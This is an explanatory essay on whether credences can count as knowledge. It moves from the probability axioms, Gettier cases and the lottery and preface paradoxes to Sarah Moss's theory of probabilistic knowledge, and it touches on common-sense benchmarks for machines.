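# Can Credences Be Knowledge, and Is Common Sense Probabilistic?

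## What do belief, credence and knowledge mean?

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, have usually reserved the word "knowledge" for full belief in what is true, and have left degrees of confidence to the theory of probability and rational choice. But Sarah Moss and some other philosophers hold that a degree of confidence can itself be knowledge. Computer scientists have since cited Moss in an argument about how to test machines for common sense. Most of the terms in these debates are ordinary words with a technical use, and a single example can show what they mean.

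Ana walks into a friend's kitchen at four in the afternoon and finds a pan of water heating on the stove. She might simply assume that the water is for tea and get out two cups. She might think tea is the most likely explanation but allow for others, and be 0.7 confident of it. Or she might know the water is for tea, because her friend has just called from the next room to say so. The example is adapted from *Every Answer Matters* (Cheng, Boratko and colleagues, 2024), which notes that people boil water to make tea, to cook and to kill germs, and that the last purpose may come to mind sooner where clean water is scarce.

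### Belief and credence

Ana's belief, or her 0.7 confidence, is in a proposition, which is a claim that is true or false depending on how the world is. Philosophers often model a proposition as a set of possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* sets out a version in which a possible world specifies every feature that matters in the context and nothing more. Three worlds are enough for Ana's kitchen: one in which the water is for tea, one in which it is for cooking, and one in which it is for drinking once the germs are dead. The proposition that the water is not for cooking is the set containing the tea world and the germ world, and it is true if the actual world is in that set.

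Full belief means taking a proposition to be true, without attaching a degree. A person can believe a proposition, disbelieve it (believe its negation) or withhold judgement. Full belief in this sense is stronger than thinking something probable and closer to being sure of it.

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, the philosopher Elizabeth Jackson puts her credence that she will go to the gym later at about 0.8 and her credence that the sun will rise tomorrow at about 0.9999, though she believes both. The textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* shows why this scale is needed with the example of a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake pedal. She stakes her life on the brakes every morning but would not stake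 it on fusion. If she then reads of a new difficulty in reactor design, she may still believe in fusion but with less confidence. Describing her mind only in terms of belief, disbelief and suspended judgement would leave out both the difference in confidence between her two beliefs and her loss of confidence in fusion.

On the usual view, the number is part of the attitude, not part of the proposition the attitude is about. Ana has a 0.7 credence in a proposition about tea, which doesn't mention 0.7 or probability. Some philosophers disagree and take a credence to be a full belief about a probability. Others think full belief is just a high enough credence, and still others think neither attitude reduces to the other. Jackson's 2020 survey, *The relationship between belief and credence*, describes these views.

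People's credences show in what they do, and the traditional way to measure them is to offer bets. If Ana regards 70 cents as the fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the water is for tea and nothing otherwise, her credence is 0.7. Some early theorists, including Bruno de Finetti, defined credence as a betting price. Few philosophers would now do so, because a person may refuse all bets on principle, and a large bet on "I will sleep well tonight" may itself keep the bettor awake. Jackson repeats a well-known counterexample, a Zen monk who has views about which mountain stands across the valley but has no preferences, and so no inclination to bet on anything. Betting is best treated as a rough measure of credence. People's credences are also often vague, and there may be no fact about whether Ana's is 0.7 or 0.72.

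### The rules of probability

Most of the theory of credence assumes that a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov set down as axioms in 1933. Let Ω be the set of all the possibilities and let P assign a number to each proposition, that is, to each set of possibilities under consideration. The axioms in their elementary form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives them, are these:

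- P(A) ≥ 0 for every proposition A.
- P(Ω) = 1.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), whenever A and B cannot both be true.

It follows that P(not A) = 1 − P(A). The possibilities, the propositions built from them and the function P together make up a probability space, an object that returns in Moss's theory. One more formula defines conditional probability, the probability of A given B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0.

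Suppose Ana's credences are 0.7 for tea, 0.2 for cooking and 0.1 for killing germs. She notices that there is no food in the house and rules out cooking. Her credence that the water is not for cooking was 0.8, so her new credence in tea should be 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875. Philosophers call this conditionalization. A person conditionalizes when she becomes certain of some evidence, and nothing stronger, and adopts the credences she already had conditional on that evidence.

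One old argument for obeying these rules is that breaking them exposes a person to sure loss. Suppose Ana has credence 0.7 in tea and 0.2 in cooking but only 0.8 in "tea or cooking", where the third axiom requires 0.9. A bettor could sell Ana one-dollar bets on tea and on cooking for 70 and 20 cents, and buy from her a one-dollar bet on "tea or cooking" for 80 cents. Whatever the water is for, her winnings and payouts cancel, and she loses ten cents. Critics object to this argument partly because it relies on the link between credence and betting. Psychologists have found that people often break the rules, so the rules describe how credences ought to fit together rather than how they always do.

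The rules of probability also leave a great deal open. Somebody who walks into the same kitchen with a credence of 0.01 in tea, and 0.99 in its negation, has broken none of them. Credences can be coherent and still absurd, just as full beliefs can be consistent and still false. A full belief is correct if it is true, but it is harder to say what makes a credence correct. One candidate is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% probability of rain. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed something close to this in the 1920s. He wrote that the best credence to have that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome will in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. But calibration belongs to a series of judgements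 and tells us little about any one of them. It is also easy to achieve without being informative, since a forecaster who announces the long-run average every day will be well calibrated and almost useless.

### Knowledge

The standards for full belief are more settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) presents the textbook starting point, which is that a person knows that p only if p is true, she believes that p, and she is justified in believing it. "Belief" here means full belief.

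The truth condition makes knowledge factive, which means that if someone knows that p, then p is true. Many people were confident in 2016 that Hillary Clinton would win the American presidential election, and some might have said they knew it. She lost, so on the standard view they did not know it, however good their reasons were. A few philosophers deny that "knows" is factive because of how people use the verb, but most treat such uses as exaggeration. The justification condition excludes guesses. If William decides for no reason that a tossed coin will land tails, and it does, he had a true belief but not knowledge.

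Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In one of his two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job and, unknown to him, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know it, because what makes it true has nothing to do with those grounds. A Gettier case is one like this, in which a justified belief is true by luck and so is not knowledge.

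Most philosophers therefore add that knowledge excludes luck, but they disagree about how to state this condition. A popular proposal is safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains it as the requirement that a person knows a true proposition only if she could not easily have believed it falsely. Ana's belief that the water is for tea is probably safe if a truthful friend has just told her so. It is not safe if the friend was joking and a flatmate happens to be making tea with that pan. The proposal leaves vague how near a possibility must be to count as easy, and Timothy Williamson, one of safety's main defenders, thinks that one may have to decide whether a person knows before one can decide whether her belief is safe. No full definition of knowledge has won general acceptance, but the later arguments rely only on the four conditions of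 belief, truth, justification and the absence of luck.

All four are stated for full belief, and Ana's 0.7 credence fits them badly. She has not made up her mind about the tea, so she does not meet the belief condition. It is also unclear what it would mean for 0.7 to be true, since the water either is for tea or is not.

### Five meanings of "70 per cent"

Part of the difficulty is that "there is a 70% probability that the water is for tea" can mean different things. It may describe Ana's credence, in which case it is about her state of mind and remains true even if she is being foolish.

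It may instead report an evidential probability, which is how likely a body of evidence makes a claim, regardless of how confident anyone is. Given the hour, the pan and the two mugs on the counter, tea may be 70% likely even if Ana, who is longing for a cup, is certain of it. Williamson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that evidence can count strongly against a hypothesis even when everyone is irrationally certain of it. He declines to give a procedure for measuring such probabilities, and some philosophers doubt that they exist.

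Chance is the objective probability of an event. A bent coin may have a 70% chance of landing heads on the next toss, and a radium atom has a chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, regardless of what people think or what evidence they have. Ana's friend has already put the water on for some purpose, so on the usual understanding of chance, the chance that it was for any particular purpose is now either 0 or 1. Even so, 0.7 may be a sensible credence for Ana.

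A frequency is how often something happens in a set of cases. If this friend boiled water a hundred times last winter and seventy of those were for tea, the frequency is 70%. Frequencies are good evidence about chances but can mislead, as when a fair coin lands heads nine times in ten. They also depend on which cases one counts. The figure for this friend will differ from the figures for all pans of water boiled at four in the afternoon and for the whole country, and the counts don't determine which figure Ana should use.

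Last, the 70% may be the share of people who say yes. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) uses ratings from 2,046 people, nearly all of them in the United States. Each judged fifty statements and answered, among other questions, "Do you agree with this statement?" A figure of 70% for a statement would mean that seven in ten of those who saw it agreed, not that anyone was 70% confident. Suppose a hundred people look at Ana's pan, and each has a credence of 0.7 that it is for tea. If each names the most likely purpose, all hundred will answer "tea", and the share is 100%. If instead seventy are certain it is for tea and thirty are certain it is for pasta, the share is 70%, but nobody has a credence of 0.7.

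Some of these quantities are linked by principles about rational credence. David Lewis proposed that a rational person who learns that the chance of an event is 0.7, and has no better information about how it will turn out, should have a credence of 0.7 in it. Philosophers have defended similar principles for frequencies and expert opinion. A show of hands should guide credence in this way only if there is reason to think the people voting are good judges of the question.

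### Common sense

Cheng and colleagues report that common sense is typically defined as the knowledge that nearly all people share, and stress that it mostly goes unspoken. *ReCoRD* (2018), a test of how well machines read, gives the example that if someone claims two songs are similar, parts of them probably sound almost identical. Reporters covering a plagiarism suit would not explain this.

The usual definition of common sense as knowledge is slightly too strong, because only truths can be known and some of what nearly everyone takes for granted may be false. Here, common sense will therefore mean everyday knowledge and assumptions that people expect one another to share. This definition leaves open whether they share facts, rough rules or probabilities.

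Most tests of common sense in machines count a single answer to each question as correct. Cheng and colleagues, citing Moss in support, would instead score a machine on how closely the spread of its answers matches the spread of people's answers. The dispute is over whether that spread is the right standard, and whether a theory about one person's credences can lend any support to a measure based on the proportion of people who give each answer.

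## Why is a high probability of being right usually thought too little for knowledge?

Suppose Ana had been 0.99 confident that the water was for tea, and right. Many philosophers would still deny that the high probability alone gave her knowledge. The English philosopher John Locke drew the underlying contrast between knowledge and probable opinion in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He confined knowledge to "visible and certain truth" and attributed all error to judgement. In the chapter *Of Probability* he compares two men who accept that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. One has followed the proof and sees that each step must hold, so he knows the theorem. The other has taken a trustworthy mathematician's word for it. He is right, and sensible to agree, but he has only probable opinion, because honest experts are sometimes wrong. Locke thought that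 we rely on such opinion in most of life, and that a reasonable person's assent should vary with the probability, from full assurance down to doubt and distrust.

### Must a person who knows be certain?

In 1971 the American philosopher Peter Unger drew a harsher conclusion, that hardly anyone knows anything. Batty's (2008) teaching notes, *Unger, "A Defense of Skepticism"*, set out his argument in two premises: if someone knows that p, then she is certain that p, and there is hardly anything of which anyone is certain. Unger defends the second premise by treating "certain" as an absolute term, like "flat". A road is really flat only if no surface could be flatter, and a close enough look at any road will turn up bumps. Likewise, a person is really certain of something only if nobody could be more certain of anything. Unger grants that much of what people believe is correct and reasonable,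 and denies only that it is knowledge.

But "certain" has more than one sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes psychological certainty, a state of mind, from epistemic certainty, which depends on how well placed a person is to judge. A fanatic may have psychological certainty without epistemic certainty. Unger later connected the two by arguing that knowing something would make it all right to be absolutely certain of it, but that absolute certainty is never all right, since it means dismissing in advance any evidence that might turn up. *Unger's argument for skepticism revisited* (2008) examines the case for each premise and finds none of it tenable.

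Infallibilism is the view that knowledge requires certainty, or evidence that excludes every possibility of error. Most epistemologists today are fallibilists, who think a person can know something on evidence that leaves some room for error. In *Is Every Theory of Knowledge False?*, Roeber supports fallibilism with a simple example. He is more confident that he exists than that Paris is the capital of France, so his credence about Paris is below the maximum, and yet he knows that Paris is the capital. Unger would reply that Roeber doesn't know this. The example therefore doesn't refute infallibilism, but it shows that infallibilists have to deny that people know such ordinary facts, which few philosophers have been willing to do.

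### Belief above a threshold

If knowledge can tolerate some risk of error, it is tempting to say that the risk must simply be small. The corresponding idea about belief is the Lockean thesis, which takes its name from Locke's degrees of assent. According to this thesis, a person fully believes a proposition just when her credence in it reaches some threshold:

S believes that p if and only if Cr(p) ≥ t,

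where Cr(p) is S's credence in p and t lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1. Some philosophers defend it only as a claim about rationality, on which it is rational to believe p just when it is rational to have a high enough credence in p. The thesis has the attraction of needing one kind of mental state where there seemed to be two. Two old puzzles show what is wrong with it, or at least what its defenders have to give up.

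Suppose the threshold for belief is 0.99, and Ana buys ticket 1 in a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. The draw has taken place, but nobody has announced the result. Her credence that ticket 1 lost is 0.999, so she believes it lost. The same is true for every other ticket. She is also certain that one of them won. If a rational person may combine her beliefs and believe the result, Ana may conclude that every ticket lost and that one of them won. This is the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961.

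The probability that k particular tickets all lost is 1 − k/1000. For ten tickets it is 0.99, which just reaches the threshold, and for eleven it is 0.989, which does not. So on the Lockean thesis, Ana believes of each of eleven tickets that it lost but does not believe that all eleven did. Raising the threshold does not avoid the contradiction, because for any threshold t below 1, it returns in a lottery with at least 1/(1 − t) tickets.

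The preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson described in 1965, does not depend on a lottery. An author has carefully checked each of the 100 claims in her book. Suppose that each claim has a 0.99 probability of being true, and that an error in one does not change the probability of an error in another. The probability that all of them are true is then 0.99^100, or about 0.37. She has good reason to believe each claim, but also to apologise in the preface for the mistakes that probably remain. With 459 such claims, the probability of at least one mistake is above 0.99. On the Lockean thesis, she then believes each claim and also believes that at least one is false.

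Kyburg himself responded by denying that a rational person must believe the conjunction of the things she believes. This keeps the threshold but conflicts with ordinary argument, which consists largely of combining separately accepted premises. A detective who believes that the thief was left-handed, and that only one of the guests is left-handed, expects to be able to draw a conclusion from the two together. The alternative is to raise the threshold to 1. Certainties can be combined safely in finite cases like these, but hardly anyone is certain of anything about lotteries, books or thieves, so hardly anyone would count as believing anything about them.

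### Why the ticket holder seems not to know

The two paradoxes are about belief, and a defender of the threshold could accept Kyburg's answer to both, but knowledge raises a further difficulty. Suppose ticket 1 lost. Ana's belief is true and the odds strongly support it, yet most people are reluctant to say that she knows, before hearing the result, that her ticket lost. If she knew that, she could sensibly throw the ticket away or sell it for a cent.

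A higher probability would not obviously be enough for knowledge either. Ana may know from a newspaper that her team won last night, even if papers get one such result in 500 wrong. She is then less likely to be right about the match than about the lottery ticket losing. A sceptic can add that for almost anything people claim to know from evidence, there is some lottery in which a given ticket is more likely to lose than the claim is to be true. A fallibilist who wants to say that Ana knows her team won, but not that the ticket lost, has to find a difference between the two cases other than their probability.

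Another argument starts from the fact that Ana's evidence is equally good for every ticket. Suppose she believes that each of tickets 1 to 999 lost, has no view about ticket 1,000, and ticket 1,000 happens to win. If odds of 999 in 1,000 are enough for knowledge, she knows that each of the other 999 tickets lost, and she could work out the winner by elimination without hearing the result. One can block this by denying that knowing each of several things means knowing them all together, as Kyburg did for belief, but it seems better to say that she did not know about any single ticket.

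One explanation is safety, the condition that a belief could not easily have been wrong. Had a different ball dropped, Ana's ticket would have won and she would have gone on believing that it had lost. The newspaper would have printed the wrong score only if somebody had made a mistake. Some philosophers instead emphasize that a misprint calls for an explanation, whereas a winning ticket does not, since some ticket had to win. Both accounts have problems. Newspapers do misprint things, and it isn't clear why a one-in-a-thousand draw should count as something that could easily have happened while a one-in-500 mistake should not. Still, nearly everyone agrees that Ana doesn't know her ticket lost, though most people would say she knows it *probably* lost.

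### Is belief a different kind of state?

If Ana does not know that her ticket lost, perhaps she should not believe it either. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, argues that she could refrain from believing it without lowering her credence. In his example, Lottie holds one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She cautiously forms no belief about whether her ticket will lose, but she believes that its chance of losing is 0.9999 and bets accordingly, so her credence that it will lose is 0.9999. Then her ticket wins. Williamson claims that Lottie has made no mistake. Her belief about the chance was true, and was even knowledge. If she had believed that her ticket would lose, she would have been mistaken, so she did not believe it, and a credence of 0.9999 is therefore not a belief.

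Williamson argues with another example that raising the threshold would not help, even if it were raised to 1. Indira knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The probability of n heads in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the probability that tails comes up at least once is exactly 1. Indira's credence that it will is also 1. But an endless run of heads is possible, as is every other particular sequence, and each has probability 0. If Indira ruled out everything with probability 0, she would have to rule out every way the tosses could go. She therefore leaves the run of heads open, and if it happens, she too has made no mistake.

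For Williamson, outright belief (also called full belief) is a disposition to rely on a proposition as a premise in deciding what to do. Lottie relies on the premise that her chance of losing is 0.9999, not on the premise that she will lose. Similarly, a juror may raise her probability that the accused is guilty as the evidence comes in, but refuse to make up her mind until the closing speeches. Reliance is also useful in reasoning. Someone who believes "A or B" and then learns "not A" can conclude B, while someone with a credence of 0.8 in each of those premises can conclude only that B has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

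A defender of the threshold can dispute the first step. After the draw, Lottie could naturally say "I thought I'd lost", and if she did think that, she was mistaken, though blamelessly. The philosophers John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre have argued that everyday belief is this weak. A fan asked at the start of a season which team she believes will win the league may name the most likely one while giving it less than an even chance. Williamson replies that the question forces a choice and so lowers the standard for "believe", which is much higher elsewhere. A preacher who tells a congregation to believe that they can be saved is not asking them to think it likely. Williamson seems right about the word, but Lottie's case still depends on whether one shares the judgement that she was wrong about nothing.

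### Can someone know what she thinks improbable?

If someone can have a high credence without belief, they may also be able to have a belief with a low credence. Roeber uses this possibility to challenge theories of knowledge generally. Almost everyone assumes that nobody can know something while thinking it less likely than not. Let K be the lowest credence that is compatible with knowing. Kim tells Tom and Jerry that she has asthma, which is true, and both believe her. Their evidence supports a credence of exactly K, but Tom's credence is slightly higher and Jerry's is lower by the same amount. They are otherwise alike. Tom knows that Kim has asthma, but Jerry does not, because his credence is below K.

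But it is hard to find anything wrong with Jerry's belief. It is true, it rests on the same evidence as Tom's, it comes from an equally reliable source, and it could no more easily have been false. These are the features from which the leading theories build knowledge, and Jerry's belief does at least as well as Tom's on all of them. (Roeber gives a version for people who doubt that there is any sharp minimum. There Jerry is merely closer than Tom to not knowing, which is just as difficult to explain.)

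Roeber thinks the theories have one good escape, which is to say that a low credence rules out knowledge only because it rules out belief. Jerry would then be nearer to not knowing simply because he is nearer to not believing. But people can apparently believe things at very low credences. Roeber imagines being sure that Kim has one of four conditions, with a credence of 0.4 in asthma and 0.2 in each of the others. He reasons that asthma is twice as likely as any rival, concludes that she has it, and recommends an inhaler. He also agrees that she probably doesn't have asthma, and bets accordingly. His belief is irrational, perhaps mad, but it is still a belief. If a credence of 0.4 does not rule out belief, and low credence rules out knowledge only by ruling out belief, then a credence of 0.4 does not rule out knowledge.

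The man in the example does not know that his conclusion is true, because his reasoning is terrible. But the example implies that the leading theories allow someone with better grounds and an equally low credence to know. Roeber tentatively concludes that philosophers should revise the theories rather than accept this. The argument's weak point is its description of the man as believing his conclusion, since one could say that he has only picked the best guess and stuck to it. Roeber answers that the man is sincere, wants the truth, and acts on his conclusion, and that it is hard to say what else belief would require.

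### Loose talk about belief

Sarah Moss answers that full belief is, strictly speaking, certainty, but that people ascribe it loosely, just as they say it is three o'clock when it is two minutes to. A driver whose credence that her brakes work is 0.9999 is close enough to certain for most purposes, so others can say that she believes it. A credence of 0.4 is too far from certainty for that.

This also suggests a way to treat the preface paradox. A train that is two minutes late is loosely on time, but thirty such delays make a passenger an hour late. Similarly, each of the author's hundred claims may be near enough to certain for her to count as believing it, while the claim that all of them are true, at 0.37, is not. Strict beliefs still combine as they should, because the problem arises only when beliefs are reported loosely.

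Williamson objects to the comparison with clock time. If "believes" were loose talk for certainty, he argues, "She believes that she passed, but she's not sure that she did" should sound as odd as "It's three o'clock, but it isn't exactly three o'clock", yet it sounds fine. He thinks that mentioning "sure" lowers the standard for "believe", much as "great" lowers the standard for "good" in "It's good, but it's not great". His evidence is how a few sentences sound, and some speakers may find the clock sentence less odd than he does. On Moss's account, full belief is strictly certainty. If knowing requires full belief, then people strictly know about as little as Unger thought, unless a credence short of certainty can be knowledge too, as Moss goes on to argue.

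### Doing without knowledge

In *Probable knowledge*, the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1968) had taken a more drastic position. He denies that knowledge matters as much as philosophers have supposed, and relies instead on belief, which for him comes in degrees. He grants that knowledge requires certainty, and that people can be certain of little beyond logic, mathematics and their immediate experience, which excludes most of science. The obvious name for what is left is "probable knowledge", but "probable" seems to contradict "knowledge". On Jeffrey's view, nobody has to settle whether Ana knows that her ticket lost, because she can work out what the ticket is worth from her credence of 0.999.

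One obstacle was that evidence itself seemed to require certainty, as it did when Ana conditionalized after ruling out cooking. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis had held that nothing could be probable unless something was certain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science* remark, Jeffrey showed how to do what Lewis thought impossible. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be possibilities of which exactly one is true, and suppose that an experience changes a person's credences in them without making her certain of any. If P is her old credence function and P′ her new one, then for any proposition A:

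P′(A) = P(A | E₁) × P′(E₁) + P(A | E₂) × P′(E₂) + …

Jeffrey's best-known example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. Suppose a shopkeeper is wondering whether a certain customer will buy the cloth. In the dim light it looks green, though it could be blue and might just possibly be violet.

| Colour | Credence before looking | Credence after looking | Credence in a sale, given that colour |
|---|---|---|---|
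| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Before looking, her credence in a sale is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.40. Afterwards it is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.665. The last column stays the same because she learned something about the cloth from the glimpse, but nothing about the customer's taste. If she had also seen moth damage, she could not use the rule in this form. In full daylight, her credence in green might rise to 1, and the rule would then give 0.8, as conditionalization does.

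Jeffrey thought that experience often changes a person's credences without making her certain of anything, even that the cloth looked green to her. *Bayesianism with a Human Face* gives the example of a recorded voice that might belong to either of two actors, Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. Listening may raise someone's credence that it is, say, Gielgud from about 0.5 to about 0.9, even though the listener could not say what in the sound raised it.

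Jeffrey's rule needs new probabilities as input, and it is not always clear what they mean. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) discusses an object that is red, blue or green with probability 1/5 each, or yellow with probability 2/5. New information then attaches 0.7 to "green or blue" and 0.3 to "red or yellow". If 0.7 is the credence the person should end up with, Jeffrey's rule applies and green gets 0.35. But 0.7 and 0.3 may instead measure how strongly the information supports each pair, in which case she still has to combine it with her earlier credences. A rule from the computer scientist Judea Pearl does this, and gives green about 0.30.

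Jeffrey's rule also doesn't distinguish a shopkeeper with a good eye from one who arrives at a credence of 0.7 in green because she hopes for a sale. Both can update from that credence exactly as the rule requires. Jeffrey can say that one judges colours better than the other, but he has given up the word "knowledge", which philosophers usually use to describe such a difference and which Moss wants to restore.

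## What is the argument that a credence can itself be knowledge?

Moss first argued that credences can be knowledge in *Epistemology Formalized* (2013), and developed the idea at length in the book *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018). The book's standard example is someone who cannot see outside and has a credence of 0.4 that it is raining. Moss holds that this credence can be knowledge in just the way a full belief can.

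Moss holds that a credence can be knowledge, but not that every credence is. One person may arrive at a credence of 0.4 in rain from a good forecast and another from a horoscope, and Moss does not think that the horoscope reader thereby knows anything. A credence, like a full belief, must meet certain conditions to count as knowledge. If a person's 0.4 credence in rain is good enough, she knows that it is 0.4 likely to be raining, not that it is raining. Whether she can know even that likelihood when it is not in fact raining is one of the harder questions about the theory.

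As MacFarlane observes in *On Probabilistic Knowledge* (2019), hardly anyone would deny that people can know that it is likely to snow this week. One could take this to be a full belief in an ordinary proposition, such as that the chance of snow is high, that it snows in most weeks like this one, that certain evidence supports snow, or that some expert is confident of it. Most philosophers accept that such beliefs can be knowledge. Moss's thesis is radical because she holds that believing snow is likely is just having a high credence in snow. If that belief can be knowledge, then so can a state of partial confidence.

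### Knowledge and content

Moss also treats the 0.7 in Ana's credence as part of the content of her belief, while the usual view treats it as part of her attitude. On Moss's view, Ana has a simple belief that it is 0.7 likely that the water is for tea. Smartt (2019), in *From outside of ethics*, describes this as a choice between a complex attitude to a simple content and a simple attitude to a complex content.

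Pavese notes in *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action* (2020) that the two claims are independent. A philosopher could agree that credences can be knowledge and still think of them as partial beliefs in plain propositions. Another could accept Moss's contents but hold that people believe them but never know them.

Moss defends the new contents by arguing that they serve several purposes that philosophers expect the contents of belief to serve, such as explaining when two people disagree. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.6 that Amy is in Amsterdam and another has a credence of 0.2. They seem to disagree. Moss's view is that they believe incompatible things, namely that it is 0.6 likely and that it is 0.2 likely, whereas the usual view is that they have different attitudes to the same proposition. Smartt thinks this is a serious problem for the usual view, because people can have different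 attitudes to a proposition without disagreeing, as when one person believes that Amy is in Amsterdam and another hopes so.

But a person can believe and hope at the same time, whereas nobody can coherently have credences of 0.6 and 0.2 in the same proposition at once. A defender of the usual view can say that the disagreement consists in this conflict between the credences. Moss's account of disagreement is neat and treats full beliefs and credences alike, but it is not the only one available.

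### Checking credences against a content

A probabilistic content is a set of probability spaces, each with its own possibilities and probability function. A person believes a probabilistic content when her credences form a probability space in that set.

Suppose Ana and her neighbour Ben are deciding whether to take umbrellas. Ana's credence that it will rain is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.4. The content "rain is more likely than not" is the set of all probability spaces in which P(rain) > 0.5. Ana's credences are in the set, since 0.7 is greater than 0.5, so she believes that rain is more likely than not. Ben's are outside it, so he does not. The same check works for other contents:

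| Content | Which probability spaces are in the set | Ana (0.7) | Ben (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain is more likely than not | Those with P(rain) > 0.5 | Believes it | Does not |
| Rain is 0.4 likely | Those with P(rain) = 0.4 | Does not | Believes it |
| It might rain | Those with some rainy possibilities | Believes it | Believes it |
| It will rain | Those with only rainy possibilities | Does not | Does not |

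Ana has one credence in rain but several beliefs about it, some more specific than others. A friend with a different credence, such as 0.55, would share her belief that rain is more likely than not. Some contents do not involve any particular number. For example, the content that life on Mars is more likely than life on Mercury is the set of probability spaces that give the first a higher probability than the second. Conditional beliefs work similarly, so someone believes that if it is raining then it is probably cloudy when their credence in cloud, given rain, is high.

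The last row of the table gives the strict version of an ordinary full belief, which for Moss is certainty. Easwaran (2018), in a review of Moss's book also titled *Probabilistic Knowledge*, uses an example to show how demanding this is. Easwaran believed that Paris is the largest city in Europe and had looked up the figures in several sources, but still could not be sure of having ruled out every possibility that London is larger.

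Probability spaces are tools for the theorist. Easwaran stresses that the functions in them do not represent chances or evidential probabilities, and that a person can think it will probably rain without having a set of these spaces in mind. A Bayesian, who describes minds using credences and the rules of probability, can therefore accept Moss's contents as a further level of description without expecting to find them in the brain.

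### Saying that someone knows what is likely

People talk about knowing what is probable as easily as they talk about knowing facts. Ana can say that she knows it will probably rain, and if Ben asks how she knows, she can reply that she has seen the sky, remembers the forecast or has spoken to a farmer. Moss goes through the usual sources of knowledge and argues that people get credences from them in the same way as they get ordinary knowledge. Smartt lists these sources as testimony, perception, inference, memory and a priori thought, meaning reasoning that does not rely on experience. If a reliable farmer can give Ana knowledge by telling her that the bridge is closed, it would be odd if he could not do so by telling her that the bridge is probably closed.

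An opponent can agree with all of this. Williamson's Lottie knew a proposition about chance, namely that her chance of losing the lottery was 0.9999. The argument from language therefore also has to show that "it will probably rain" does not just report a fact about chances or evidence.

Ana says that it will probably rain, and Ben, who has heard a later forecast, says, "No, it probably won't." He seems to be contradicting her. If "it will probably rain" meant that the speaker's evidence makes rain likely, they could both be right, and Ben's "no" would be out of place. If it meant that their combined evidence makes rain likely, they would disagree, but Ana should not have said it before finding out what Ben had heard.

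Another kind of example comes from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, whose work on words like "might" and "probably" Moss partly follows. We can easily suppose that it is raining and that our evidence makes rain unlikely, but it is much harder to make sense of "Suppose that it is raining and it probably isn't raining." If "probably" were about our evidence, the two suppositions should be equally easy.

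These examples count against particular translations of "probably", and someone who thinks the word states a fact about evidence can look for a better one. Pavese points out that even Moss accepts that such sentences are sometimes about chances or about a body of evidence that the context picks out, so the disagreement is over whether they always are. If a translation of this kind always works, then the way people talk shows only that they know facts about probabilities. If none does, at least some of the knowledge that people claim when they say "I know it's likely" is knowledge of something other than such a fact, and a credence is the obvious candidate.

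### Credences that are right by luck

Moss argues that there are Gettier cases for credences as well as for full beliefs. In one example, Alice and her friend Bert take part in a psychology study. The experimenters inject some participants with adrenaline and others with salt water, tell Alice nothing about the injection, and send everyone to meet their friends. Alice gets adrenaline. When she meets Bert, she notices her fluttering nerves and becomes highly confident that she finds him attractive. Moss adds that "indeed, she probably does."

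Alice's credence is reasonable, since she has no idea that the syringe contained anything to make her nervous. It also fits the situation, but only by luck, because the adrenaline would have made her just as confident if she had felt nothing for Bert. Moss concludes that the credence is justified but not knowledge.

Moss also has an example about fly specimens bought by mail order, which could be filled in as follows. A student buys a jar of fruit flies labelled "30% white-eyed" from a supplier in a catalogue. She takes out a fly without looking at it, and her credence that it has white eyes is 0.3. The label is accurate, but unknown to her, every other supplier in the catalogue prints invented figures, and she chose this one at random. Her credence matches the proportion in the jar, and she had no reason to distrust the label, but she could very easily have had a very inaccurate credence.

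Both examples are a problem for a Bayesian who judges credences only by whether they obey the rules of probability and fit the person's evidence. A classmate whose catalogue contains only honest suppliers would have the same evidence as the student and the same credence of 0.3, and both would have reasoned impeccably, yet the classmate seems to be better placed. When two full beliefs differ in this way, philosophers usually say that one person knows and the other does not, and Moss sees no reason to treat credences differently. She also argues that the conditions philosophers have proposed for knowledge, such as that it comes from a reliable process or from the exercise of a skill, apply to credences as well as to full beliefs. Philosophers disagree about how to apply the safety condition to credences.

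An opponent can reply that the luck really affects a full belief. The student believes that 30% of the flies in the jar have white eyes, and this belief about a frequency is an ordinary Gettier case. Her credence about the single fly is lucky only because she derived it from that belief. Similarly, Alice may have relied on the false assumption that Bert was making her nervous. If this is right, the defect in both credences comes from a full belief that is not knowledge, and the cases don't show whether a credence can itself be knowledge.

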